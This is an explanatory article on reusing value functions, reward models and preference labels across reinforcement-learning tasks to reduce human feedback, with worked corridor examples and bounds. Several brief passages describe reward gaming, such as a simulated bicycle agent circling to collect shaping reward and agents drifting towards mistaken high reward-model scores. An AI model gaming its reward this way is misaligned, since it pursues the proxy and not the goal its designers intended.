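# Transferring learned value functions and reward models across tasks to reduce human feedback in reinforcement learning

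## Value functions, reward models and the human work behind them

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the right reward. A program can test whether a drawer is open, for example, but it cannot easily test whether a robot handled a cup gently. People instead supply the missing information by demonstrating the task, comparing attempts, scoring them, or taking over when the agent goes wrong. Software then uses this information to fit a reward model, which estimates the reward, or a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come.

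Most of this human work serves only one task. When robots learn from people's comparisons, somebody must typically collect new labels for each task (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *PrefO2O*). *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports that PEBBLE, a leading method of the time, needed 25,000 comparisons to teach a simulated robot arm to open one drawer. A scripted teacher, a program that reads the true reward and stands in for a person, could answer that many questions. A person would need 21 to 35 hours, at the three to five seconds per comparison that contractors took in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Teaching the arm to open a window would then require a new set of comparisons, although much of what the first set conveyed about reaching, gripping and pulling applies there too.

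Transfer means reusing what an agent learned on an earlier task (the source task) in a new one (the target task). In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) suggested that an expert's value function could be reused in several settings with similar states and actions, which would reduce the feedback people have to give. An expert here is a person, or a policy that people trained or wrote, whose behaviour counts as good evidence of what to do. The survey found too few studies of value-function methods to compare them with the alternatives. Reward models can also reuse human feedback across tasks. In *CLIFT* (2026), a project on humanoid robots, an evaluator made 100 judgments about which of two attempts was better. The team trained a single reward model for all its tasks, reasoning that a good grasp or a smooth motion looks much the same from one task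 to another.

### Tasks, rewards and values

The standard description of a task is a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition dynamics that give the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

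The return of a run is its discounted total reward:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. Three further quantities follow from the return. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onward under a given policy. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is their difference:

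A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

It measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice. One identity ties Q to V:

Q(s,a) = expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state. The average is over the transition dynamics, so Q contains information about what each action does. V also depends on the dynamics, but only through the outcomes the policy can bring about.

A small example makes the difference visible. Take a corridor of cells numbered 1 to 5 and an agent with two buttons, left and right. Entering cell 5 pays a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other move pays nothing, and pressing left in cell 1 leaves the agent where it is. With γ = 0.9, the best policy always presses right, and its values are these:

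| Cell | V | Q(right) | Q(left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

Cell 4 is one step from the reward, so its value is 1, and each further step back multiplies the value by 0.9. Pressing left in cell 4 moves the agent to cell 3, whose value of 0.9 is discounted to 0.81 because it comes one step later. The advantage of pressing left is 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. Pressing right has an advantage of zero in every cell because the policy always presses right.

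### What people supply and what software fits to it

Comparisons are the most common input. A person watches two short segments of behaviour and gives a preference label, a judgment of which is better. The usual way to turn such labels into a reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. Write R(A) for the sum of the model's predicted rewards over segment A. The predicted probability that the person prefers A to B is

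P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [ exp R(A) + exp R(B) ]

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's labels as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of their probability over the whole set. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the difference is plain.

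The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards. If the segments are equally long, adding the same constant to the reward at every step changes no prediction, so the labels don't determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues addressed this by normalizing the learned reward to zero mean and constant standard deviation. The same ambiguity affects a reward model moved to another task, where a score of 2 may not mean the same thing as it did in the original task.

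The formula also assumes that people judge segments by summed reward, and there is evidence against this. Work from 2022 found that differences in regret, the amount by which behaviour falls short of the best available, predict human answers better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this approach for its simulated labels. Suppose that in one clip from the corridor the agent moves from cell 1 to cell 2, and in another it moves from cell 4 to cell 3. Both earn nothing, so the formula, given the true reward, predicts that each is equally likely to be chosen. A person would probably choose the first, which has no regret, over the second, which has a regret of 0.19. A reward model fitted to such answers will absorb some of the information in the advantage. Christiano and colleagues may have seen this effect when their simulated robots, trained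 with 1,400 scripted labels, did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. They thought this might be because the learned model gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward. That helps on the source task, but on a target task with different dynamics, the model could carry over old assumptions about the effects of actions.

Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations of a task done well and looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be the best choice. Many reward functions usually fit the demonstrations, and Kaufmann and colleagues list this among the method's basic difficulties, along with the trouble agents have in outperforming their demonstrator. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, used a simpler method, treating each demonstration as preferred to a stretch of random behaviour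 and applying the Bradley–Terry formula. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the weights further than demonstrations can, because a demonstration implies only that it is better than other behaviour from the same starting state, while a comparison can rank any two trajectories. This result concerns what each kind of input can establish in principle, but a single comparison carries little information, and a useful set of them may take longer to collect than a few demonstrations.

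With scores, a person rates one piece of behaviour, say from 1 to 10. Metz and colleagues fitted their reward model by minimising the squared error between its summed predictions and the score. Other methods interpret scores differently. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, TAMER treats them as samples of the best policy's Q, while the later COACH treats them as samples of the advantage. This choice matters when reusing the result. When the agent presses right in cell 2, the reward is 0, Q is 0.81 and the advantage is 0, so a trainer's rating of "good" cannot represent all three.

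A person intervenes by taking over from the agent or blocking its action during training. If the person also shows what the agent should have done, the corrected segment counts as preferred to the original and the Bradley–Terry formula applies again, as it does to the corrections in Metz and colleagues' experiments. Kaufmann and colleagues class an emergency stop without a correction as a supplement to other feedback, since it carries too little information to learn a reward from on its own.

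No single kind of feedback works best for every task. Metz and colleagues used a program to generate six kinds of feedback for ten simulated environments, with 10,000 items of each kind. Descriptions, which score groups of similar states and actions, generally gave the best results, but demonstrations did better on a swimming task. Because no people gave the feedback, the experiment did not measure how much effort each kind would take a person.

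### Adding guidance without changing the goal

An agent that receives its first reward only at the end of a long task may explore for a long time before reaching it. Adding smaller rewards along the way can guide the agent, but it may then learn the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

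Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward r for a move from s to s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. To see why it keeps the best policy, add up the extra terms over a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each as usual:

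[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run ends in a terminal state where Φ is zero, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀). In an endless run with γ below 1 and a bounded Φ, the first term approaches zero, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes, and the total is again −Φ(s₀). Because the agent cannot influence where it starts, shaping changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

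In the corridor, let Φ be a tenth of the cell number in cells 1 to 4, and zero in cell 5. An agent that walks straight from cell 2 to cell 5 collects extra rewards of 0.07, 0.06 and −0.4, which sum to −0.2 after discounting. An agent that first steps back to cell 1 collects −0.11, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 and −0.4, which also sum to −0.2 after discounting. Shaping therefore lowers the return of the direct walk from 0.81 to 0.61 and that of the detour from 0.656 to 0.456, and the difference between them stays at 0.154.

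Klassen uses the identity linking Q and V to show that, for any policy, potential-based shaping changes V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s) and Q(s,a) to Q(s,a) − Φ(s). The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), therefore stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the rewards and dynamics, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

The guarantee covers a potential that stays fixed during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, and requires that potential to be zero at terminal states. Researchers differ on what to do when a time limit cuts an episode short. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, require the potential to be zero in that case too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance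 Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the ordinary potential and accept a small leftover term, at most about 4% of the largest potential in their setting.

Even when shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, whether it speeds up learning depends on the choice of potential Φ. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a grid through the one gap in a line of lava. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training. Their potentials were negative everywhere except at terminal states, and lava is a terminal state, so stepping into it produced an immediate bonus. The bonus cancels out over a whole episode, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this. An expert's value function is one natural candidate for Φ.

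### Two changes to the corridor

Suppose the reward moves from cell 5 to cell 1 and the buttons work as before. The old V and Q are now misleading because both encode the old goal. V still rises from left to right, giving cell 4 a value of 1 and cell 2 a value of 0.81, when the correct values are now the reverse. Q still gives the right button the higher value in every cell, so an agent that follows it moves away from the reward.

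If the reward is returned to cell 5 and the buttons are swapped, so that pressing left moves the agent right, V is still correct in every cell, because each cell has the same neighbours and is as far from the reward as it was originally. Q is now wrong. In cell 4 it still gives the right button a value of 1 and the left button 0.81, so an agent that follows it will keep pressing right, move back to cell 1 and stay there against the wall. A reward model would still be correct if it scored the cell the agent enters, but not if it scored the button.

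V stays correct after the swap because it doesn't include which button does what. For the same reason, the agent can't choose a button from V alone and has to try both to see which leads to the higher-valued cell. The swap is also an unusually easy change to transfer across, because the agent can still reach every neighbouring cell. If the buttons sometimes failed, V would be somewhat too high. Such errors can be bounded theoretically by how much the rewards and dynamics of the two tasks differ.

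### Human labels and environment steps

Training by human feedback requires labels from people and steps taken by the agent in its environment. Once people have labelled a small sample of behaviour, a reward model trained on those labels can score any number of further steps. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks and came close to the results of training on the true reward. They used 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game, and overall needed labels on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Labelling still cost more than computing. They estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

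Older research on transfer mostly measures learning by the number of steps an agent takes in its environment. In *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Taylor and Stone (2009) list measures such as the agent's initial performance on the target task and the time it takes to reach a set level, and they use learning time as a proxy for the amount of data the agent gathers. They also observe that most methods leave out the time spent on the source task. The same question arises with human feedback, where a total may or may not include the labels people provided to train the source model.

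Transfer can reduce the steps an agent needs to learn a task without reducing the human labels, or the reverse. If a programmer has already written the task's reward, a good potential may sharply cut the number of steps, but there are no labels to save. A reused reward model can save labels while saving few steps. Christiano and colleagues taught an agent to keep level with other cars in the driving game Enduro using roughly 1,300 human comparisons and 4 million frames of play. A reward model that already fitted the game would have made the comparisons unnecessary, but the agent might still have needed most of the frames.

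## Checking what two tasks share

Before reusing anything, it helps to list how the target task differs from the source task. The list can follow the parts of a Markov decision process: start states, reward, transition dynamics, states, actions and discount factor. Taylor and Stone illustrate these differences with mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must reach the top of a hill. The start states change if the car begins elsewhere on the slope. The reward changes if it depends on the distance to the goal instead of being −1 on every step. A stronger motor or a slicker surface changes the dynamics. Removing the option to coast changes the actions, and describing the car by its velocity alone changes the states.

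What to transfer depends on which of these has changed. *Transfer of Task Representation in Reinforcement Learning using Policy-based Proto-value Functions* (Ferrante, Lazaric and Restelli, 2008) distinguishes goal transfer, where only the goal moves, from dynamics transfer, where only the transition dynamics change. In a simulated grid of three rooms, the researchers transferred features that an agent could combine into a new value function. Features based on the rooms' layout were good enough when the goal moved to another corner. When the dynamics changed instead, features biased towards the old policy's route did better.

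Two tasks can use the same name for actions with different effects. If the mountain car faces the other way, "forward" pushes it left instead of right, even though the list of actions is unchanged. The swapped buttons in the corridor create the same problem. Someone who notices that only the labels have moved can repair the old Q by swapping its two columns.

Some differences in actions can't be repaired this way. In *Transfer Reinforcement Learning in Heterogeneous Action Spaces using Subgoal Mapping*, Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe two agents on a grid, one that moves diagonally and one that moves only horizontally and vertically. The second agent needs two moves to match one diagonal move, so their actions can't be translated one to one. Even V will be somewhat wrong, because discounting depends on the number of steps to the goal, which differs between the agents. Robots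 with different bodies raise the same problem on a larger scale.

The discount factor is easy to overlook when comparing two tasks. If an agent receives a reward of 1 on every step forever, the value of its state is 10 with γ = 0.9 and 20 with γ = 0.95, so values learned with one setting are wrong for the other.

### What survives each difference

The table covers six things an agent might carry over and assumes that only one part of the task changes at a time. V, Q and the advantage are those of the best policy. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of chosen features, such as distance travelled or objects dropped. If a reward is a weighted sum of those features, applying the same weights to the totals gives the policy's value under that reward.

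| | New start states | New reward | New dynamics | New states or actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | Yes | No: it adds up the old reward | Only if the agent can reach the same outcomes as quickly | Needs a match between old and new states; new actions matter only if they change what the agent can reach |
| Q | Yes | No: it adds up the old reward | No: it includes the old effect of each action | Needs a match for both states and actions |
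| Advantage | Yes | No, unless the change is potential-based shaping, which cancels out | No: it compares the old effects of actions | Needs a match for both states and actions |
| Reward model | Yes | Only the parts that both rewards share | Yes, if it scores outcomes and has not absorbed the old dynamics | Yes, if the new task supplies the inputs it reads |
| Successor features | Yes | Yes, if the new reward is a weighted sum of the same features | No: the totals depend on where actions used to lead | Needs a match for both, and the same features |
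| Preference labels | Yes | Only for pairs that both rewards rank the same way | Mostly: the clips still show the same events | Yes, if the clips can be described in the new task's terms |

Changing the start states doesn't invalidate any of the items, because each refers to a state, a step or a clip regardless of how the agent got there. But a learned version may be inaccurate around the new start if the agent rarely visited that area on the source task.

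Two other entries need a caution. When the reward changes, successor features give the value of the old policy, and that policy may be poor for the new goal. When the dynamics change, preference labels can mislead if people judged the clips by how far the agent fell short of what was possible. For example, a slow climb that looked clumsy for a car with a strong motor may be the best a car with a weak motor can do.

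### How far apart the values can be

Small differences between tasks should cause small differences in value, and we can calculate how small. Suppose two tasks have the same states, actions and discount factor, and rewards between 0 and Rmax. Let Δr be the largest difference between their rewards for any state and action. For each state and action, the L1 difference in dynamics is the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between the two tasks' probabilities of reaching that state. Let Δp be the largest L1 difference for any state and action.

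Write Q₁ and Q₂ for the best policies' action values in the two tasks, V₁ and V₂ for the corresponding state values, and D for the largest gap between Q₁ and Q₂ anywhere. The identity linking Q to V lets us split the gap for one state and action into three parts:

Q₁(s,a) − Q₂(s,a) = (r₁ − r₂) + γ Σ p₁(s′)[V₁(s′) − V₂(s′)] + γ Σ [p₁(s′) − p₂(s′)] V₂(s′)

The reward part, r₁ − r₂, is at most Δr. In the middle part, each V is the highest Q in its state, so V₁ and V₂ differ by at most D. Averaging cannot increase this difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so the middle part is at most γD.

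The last part contains the difference in dynamics. V₂ lies between 0 and Rmax/(1−γ), which is the return from collecting the top reward forever. Because both sets of probabilities sum to 1, subtracting a constant from V₂ doesn't change the sum. Subtracting the midpoint of the range leaves numbers no larger than Rmax/(2(1−γ)) in either direction, so this part is at most γ·Δp·Rmax/(2(1−γ)). Together the three limits give

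D ≤ Δr + γD + γ·Δp·Rmax / (2(1−γ))

and moving γD to the left-hand side gives the bound:

D ≤ [ Δr + γ·Δp·Rmax / (2(1−γ)) ] / (1−γ)

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, prove a result for V that implies the same limit. Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, bound the effects of reward and dynamics separately. Their term for the dynamics is twice as large because their bound also allows negative rewards.

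With γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, values run from 0 to 10. If the rewards differ by at most 0.05 and the dynamics are identical, the bound is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. If the rewards are identical and Δp is 0.1, the bound is 0.45/0.1 = 4.5, nearly half the range of values. A Δp of 0.1 is a small change. For example, if an action that always worked now fails one time in twenty, one outcome loses 0.05 of probability and another gains 0.05. Small differences in dynamics raise the bound this much because one changed transition can affect every later reward.

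Whether a gap matters depends on how close the actions are in value. If every Q is off by less than half the best action's lead over the next best, the best action stays the same. In the corridor the smallest lead is 0.073, in cell 1, so errors below about 0.036 cannot change which button the agent prefers. For larger errors, Csáji and Monostori quote an earlier theorem about an agent that looks one step ahead and picks the action leading to the best-valued outcome. If its values are off by at most e, it loses at most 2γe/(1−γ), or 18e when γ = 0.9. With a gap of 0.5, the agent could therefore lose as much as 9 points out of 10, although that too is a worst case.

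### Why the bound is loose and what tightens it

The best-known related bound is the simulation lemma, which compares the value of one fixed policy in two tasks. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual proof overcounts the error. The proof adds another 5% of misplaced probability at every step, which reaches 100% after 20 steps. In fact, at least 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the probability is still in the right place by then. The corrected formula lowers the 4.5 above to 3.1. The correction matters more when the agent looks further ahead. With γ = 0.99 and the same Δp, the older formula allows a gap of 495 on a scale of 100, and the corrected one allows 83.

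No formula that uses only Δr and Δp can give a tighter limit, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of tasks that reaches theirs exactly. In one task, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it has a 5% chance at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave.

Few pairs of tasks are like this. Suppose the corridor's buttons fail 5% of the time and leave the agent where it is. Δp is 0.1, and Δr is 0.05 because a press in cell 4 now earns 0.95 on average. The bound allows a gap of 5, although no value in the corridor exceeds 1. The largest real gap, in cell 1, is 0.015. A failed press only delays the agent by one step, but the bound allows for the loss of all later reward.

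A tighter measure has to consider which states the misplaced probability goes to. *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues, 2020) provides one for lifelong learning, in which an agent meets a series of tasks and tries to learn each one faster than the last. The measure gives each state and action its own distance, which weights every difference in probability by the value of the state it leads to and then adds the discounted distances that the agent could meet afterwards. For the corridor with unreliable buttons, it limits the gap to about 0.85, which is still far above 0.015 but much more informative than 5.

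Lecarpentier and colleagues also built a learning algorithm on this measure. It extends RMax, an older algorithm that assumes every untried action has the highest possible value until experience shows otherwise. Their version instead uses the old task's Q plus the distance between the tasks whenever that sum is lower. The agent estimates the distance as it explores, so it doesn't need complete knowledge of either task. If the tasks are too different, this upper limit has no effect and the agent learns as it would from scratch.

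They tested the algorithm on 15 tasks in an 11-by-11 grid, with goal rewards between 0.8 and 1 and up to a 10% chance of slipping. It benefited from transfer on the second task, while a rival method that pools the values of past tasks did not benefit until the twelfth. A program supplied the rewards, so transfer saved environment steps, not human labels.

Bisimulation metrics compare states across tasks, even when the states have different names or descriptions. Two states are close if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to next states that are themselves close. The version that Tao and colleagues define is at least as tight as the bound derived above. In *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), they extend it to tasks with different actions and limit the loss from reusing a policy. With γ = 0.9 and the best available matching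 of actions, the loss is at most 20 times the largest distance between matched states, plus 19 times the policy's shortfall on the source task, so a flawed source policy can be as much of a problem as a poor match.

Matching similar states can also transfer the wrong values. Lecarpentier and colleagues describe a T-shaped maze in which the reward is at the end of one arm in the source task and at the end of the other in the target task. An earlier transfer method matches states by their immediate rewards and transitions, which are the same in both tasks along the stem and at the junction. It therefore copies values that send the agent down the wrong arm, and the agent may take arbitrarily long to unlearn them. According to Taylor and Stone, a 2005 comparison of three similarity measures found that none was always best.

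A direct measure of similarity would be how much the transfer helps. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) notes that most measures of this kind are available only after the agent has learned the target task, which is too late to help decide whether to transfer. It also describes a less demanding way to compare dynamics, which is to train a model to predict the next state on one task and measure its errors on the other. This takes environment steps but no human labels. Comparing rewards is harder when the reward comes from people, because nobody can calculate Δr without asking them.

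### Fifty comparisons before transfer

About 50 human comparisons give a first indication of whether an old reward model suits the target task. The comparisons use short clips of random behaviour and of the old policy, all recorded on the target task, plus a demonstration or two if any exist. A person picks the better clip in each pair without seeing the reward model's scores. The test measures how often the model assigns the higher total reward to the clip the person picked. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, the labelling takes less than five minutes. A similar test can be used for a value function if the person judges which of two situations is closer to success.

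Suppose the model agrees with the person on 45 of 50 pairs. The observed rate is 90%, but another 50 pairs would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that suits small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit the result. With p = 0.9, n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n) = (0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077

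which runs from roughly 79% to 96%. A model that agrees on 35 pairs has an interval of 56% to 81%, so it probably contains something useful but needs new labels. At 25 pairs the interval is 37% to 63%, and the model may be no better than a coin. Agreement on only 5 pairs would suggest that the goal has been reversed, as when the corridor's reward moves to the other end. Quadrupling the sample to 200 pairs, with the same 90% agreement, narrows the interval to between 85% and 93%.

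If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, half of those answers will be wrong, and even a perfect model will agree with only about 95% of all answers. A result of 45 out of 50 may therefore be close to the best possible score.

The score also depends on the choice of pairs. Pairs in which one clip is obviously better inflate it, so the sample should include close calls. The test can also miss rare faults. If one clip in a hundred shows the robot crushing a cup, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 clips in the test will show it. Agreement measures only the order in which the model ranks clips, so it doesn't resolve the ambiguities in the reward's scale and zero point.

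The most serious gap is in states the agent has not reached yet. The clips show how it behaves before training on the target task, and training will change that behaviour. Clips of an arm that has only fumbled near a cup provide no evidence about how the model scores a tight grip. Training also pushes the agent towards whatever the model scores highly, including anything it scores highly by mistake. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related result for learned models of an environment, where the upper bound on the error in a policy's estimated value grows as the policy departs from the one that collected the data.

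A high score before training is therefore a reason to start with the old model, but only weak evidence that it will stay reliable throughout training. The test should be repeated with new clips once the agent's behaviour has changed noticeably, alongside the other checks for harm during training. Each repeat takes another few minutes of labelling, and if agreement has fallen, the new labels show where the model needs correcting.

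## Starting a new task from an expert's value function

If an old value function still ranks states correctly on the target task, an agent can copy its values into the new Q-function before training starts. It can also use them as a shaping potential, which gives a small extra reward for moving to a better state. Or it can look only a few steps ahead and use the old value function to score the state it reaches.

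An expert's V usually comes from recorded demonstrations. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, add up the discounted reward that followed each recorded state and train a network to predict that total. Another common method, temporal-difference learning, adjusts V(s) towards r + γV(s′) at every recorded step. Both methods require the reward at each step, so a video of a person doing the task is not enough by itself.

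### Copying values and shaping rewards

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, corrects its estimate after every move from s to s′:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the error, the difference between what the agent has just seen and what it predicted. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in one update.

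In the corridor with its buttons swapped, the old V is still correct but the old Q is not. The agent can use the old V as the starting value of both buttons in each cell. In cell 2, pressing right now moves the agent left to cell 1, and the error is 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154. With α = 0.5, the value of pressing right falls from 0.81 to 0.733. Pressing left leads to cell 3, where the error is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, so its value stays at 0.81. After one wrong press in a cell, the correct button has the higher value there. With these starting values, an agent that always presses the higher-valued button, and picks at random when they tie, gets from cell 1 to the reward in at most 11 presses. An agent that starts with all values at zero presses at random until it first finds the reward, which takes 20 presses on average.

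Shaping instead starts Q at zero and sets the potential Φ equal to the old V. Pressing right in cell 2 now adds 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154 to the reward, the same error as before. Pressing left adds nothing.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that the two methods always match when the agent stores Q in a table. Suppose one agent starts from some table and receives shaping rewards, while another starts from the same table plus Φ(s) and receives only ordinary rewards. If they have had the same experiences and their tables still differ by exactly Φ(s), the next error of the agent with the copied values is

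r + γ max [ Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′) ] − Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

where Q is the shaped agent's table. Φ(s′) is the same for every action, so it can move outside the maximum:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

This is the shaped agent's error, so both tables change by the same amount and the difference between them remains Φ(s). Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state, so the two agents also choose each action with the same probability. Wiewiora concluded that an agent with a table may as well copy the potential into Q and leave the learning algorithm unchanged.

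*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this result unrealistically strict, because both agents must see the same sequence of samples. This objection is weak when the values are stored in a table. If two agents have the same probability of choosing each action after the same history, any given sequence is as likely for one agent as for the other, even if no two runs are alike.

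The equivalence also means that a badly chosen potential is as harmful as badly chosen starting values. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when an agent must find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search take time exponential in the number of states and actions. If the values are too high, untried actions look better than tried ones, and the agent finds the goal in polynomial time in a deterministic environment.

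### Why neural networks are different

A table stores a separate value for each state and action, but a neural network computes all its values from shared weights. Updating the network in one state therefore also changes values in states the agent has not reached yet, and can erase copied values before the agent uses them. A shaping potential avoids this because it stays outside the network and affects every reward throughout training.

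*Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in robots that first train in a simulator. When the simulator supplies only the starting weights, performance often drops sharply early in real-world training. Shaping can also hurt performance. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the widely used soft actor-critic algorithm did worse with shaping than with the original reward. They attribute this partly to the changed scale of the rewards and values, to which the algorithm is sensitive.

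The equivalence also holds if the old V stays frozen and the network learns only a correction f, so that Q(s,a) = V(s) + f(s,a). The error then contains γV(s′) − V(s), as it does with shaping, and f receives identical updates. Other methods transfer less. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026) copies only the first layer of the value networks, for example from a reaching task to a sliding task, because deeper layers depend more on the task. It compares this with training from scratch, which does not establish how many layers to copy. *ProDVI* (2026) needs no source task. It has a language model write code about the environment's dynamics and uses that code to pretrain part of the value network.

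Mehimeh (2025), in *Value Function Initialization for Knowledge Transfer and Jump-start in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offers a method called DQInit that keeps the old values outside the network and blends them with the new ones:

Q(s,a) = K · Q_new(s,a) + (1 − K) · Q_old(s,a)

K measures how familiar the agent is with an action in a given state. The agent groups similar states into bins, counts its visits N to each combination of bin and action, and sets K = (N/m)^p. After m visits, it no longer uses the old value. In the mountain-car experiments, m was 100 and p was 10, so K was about 0.001 after 50 visits and 0.35 after 90. A state that the agent first reaches late in training gets as much help from the old values as one it saw at the start. It might get none if the old values were faded out on a fixed schedule.

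The old values come from tables because networks trained on slightly different tasks can give very different Q-values, even when the best behaviour hardly changes. During each source task, the agent runs ordinary Q-learning on the binned states alongside its network. Across tasks, it stores only summaries, such as each entry's average or highest value. On a new task, it can choose actions using the blended Q, train its network towards the blend, and train its policy to stay close to the one derived from the old values.

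Mehimeh tested this on three classic control problems, with 30 source tasks and 30 target tasks for each. The tasks differed in physical details such as the length of a pole that the agent had to balance. The old values improved early performance on all three problems. When the agent used them only to choose actions, its performance often declined later. Combining all three uses gave the most stable results. Tables worked at least as well as stored networks, but these problems have at most four variables to bin. With 20 bins per variable, four variables give 160,000 bins, and each additional variable multiplies that by 20, so a robot with many joints would need a better way of grouping states.

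### Mapping one task onto another

If the target task has different states or actions, the old values need translating. Taylor, Stone and Liu (2007), in *Transfer Learning via Inter-Task Mappings for Temporal Difference Learning*, wrote the translations by hand for Keepaway, a simulated soccer game in which keepers try to keep the ball from takers. They transferred values from a game with three keepers and two takers to one with four keepers and three takers. The larger game has 19 state variables instead of 13, and the player with the ball has four actions instead of three.

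Their mapping pairs every variable and action in the target task with its closest counterpart in the source task. "Pass to the third closest teammate" has no exact counterpart, so they paired it with "pass to the second closest". The main version of their value function adds up weights, each tied to one action and a small range of one state variable. A program copies each weight to every matching place in the mapping and fills any remaining gaps with the average weight. The players then train as usual. At first they value passes to the second and third closest teammates equally, and they have to learn the difference.

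The table shows how many simulated hours the keepers needed before they could hold the ball for 11.5 seconds on average.

| Source episodes | Source hours | Target hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.84 | 30.84 |
| 250 | 0.67 | 16.98 | 17.65 |
| 3,000 | 9.67 | 9.12 | 18.79 |
| 6,000 | 21.65 | 8.56 | 30.21 |

The two longer periods of source training further reduced training time on the target task, but they raised the total training time. The copied values gave little immediate advantage, but they helped the keepers learn faster afterwards. After 1,000 source episodes, keepers held the ball for 8.92 seconds at the start of the target task, compared with 8.46 seconds without transfer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

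More random exploration would have achieved part of this gain without any transfer. The keepers originally chose a random action 1% of the time. When Taylor and colleagues raised this to 5%, learning from scratch took 17.57 hours instead of 30.84. Starting from 1,000 source episodes, also at 5%, reduced this to 12.84 hours. Transfer saved 27% of the training time on the target task at 5%, compared with 45% at 1%.

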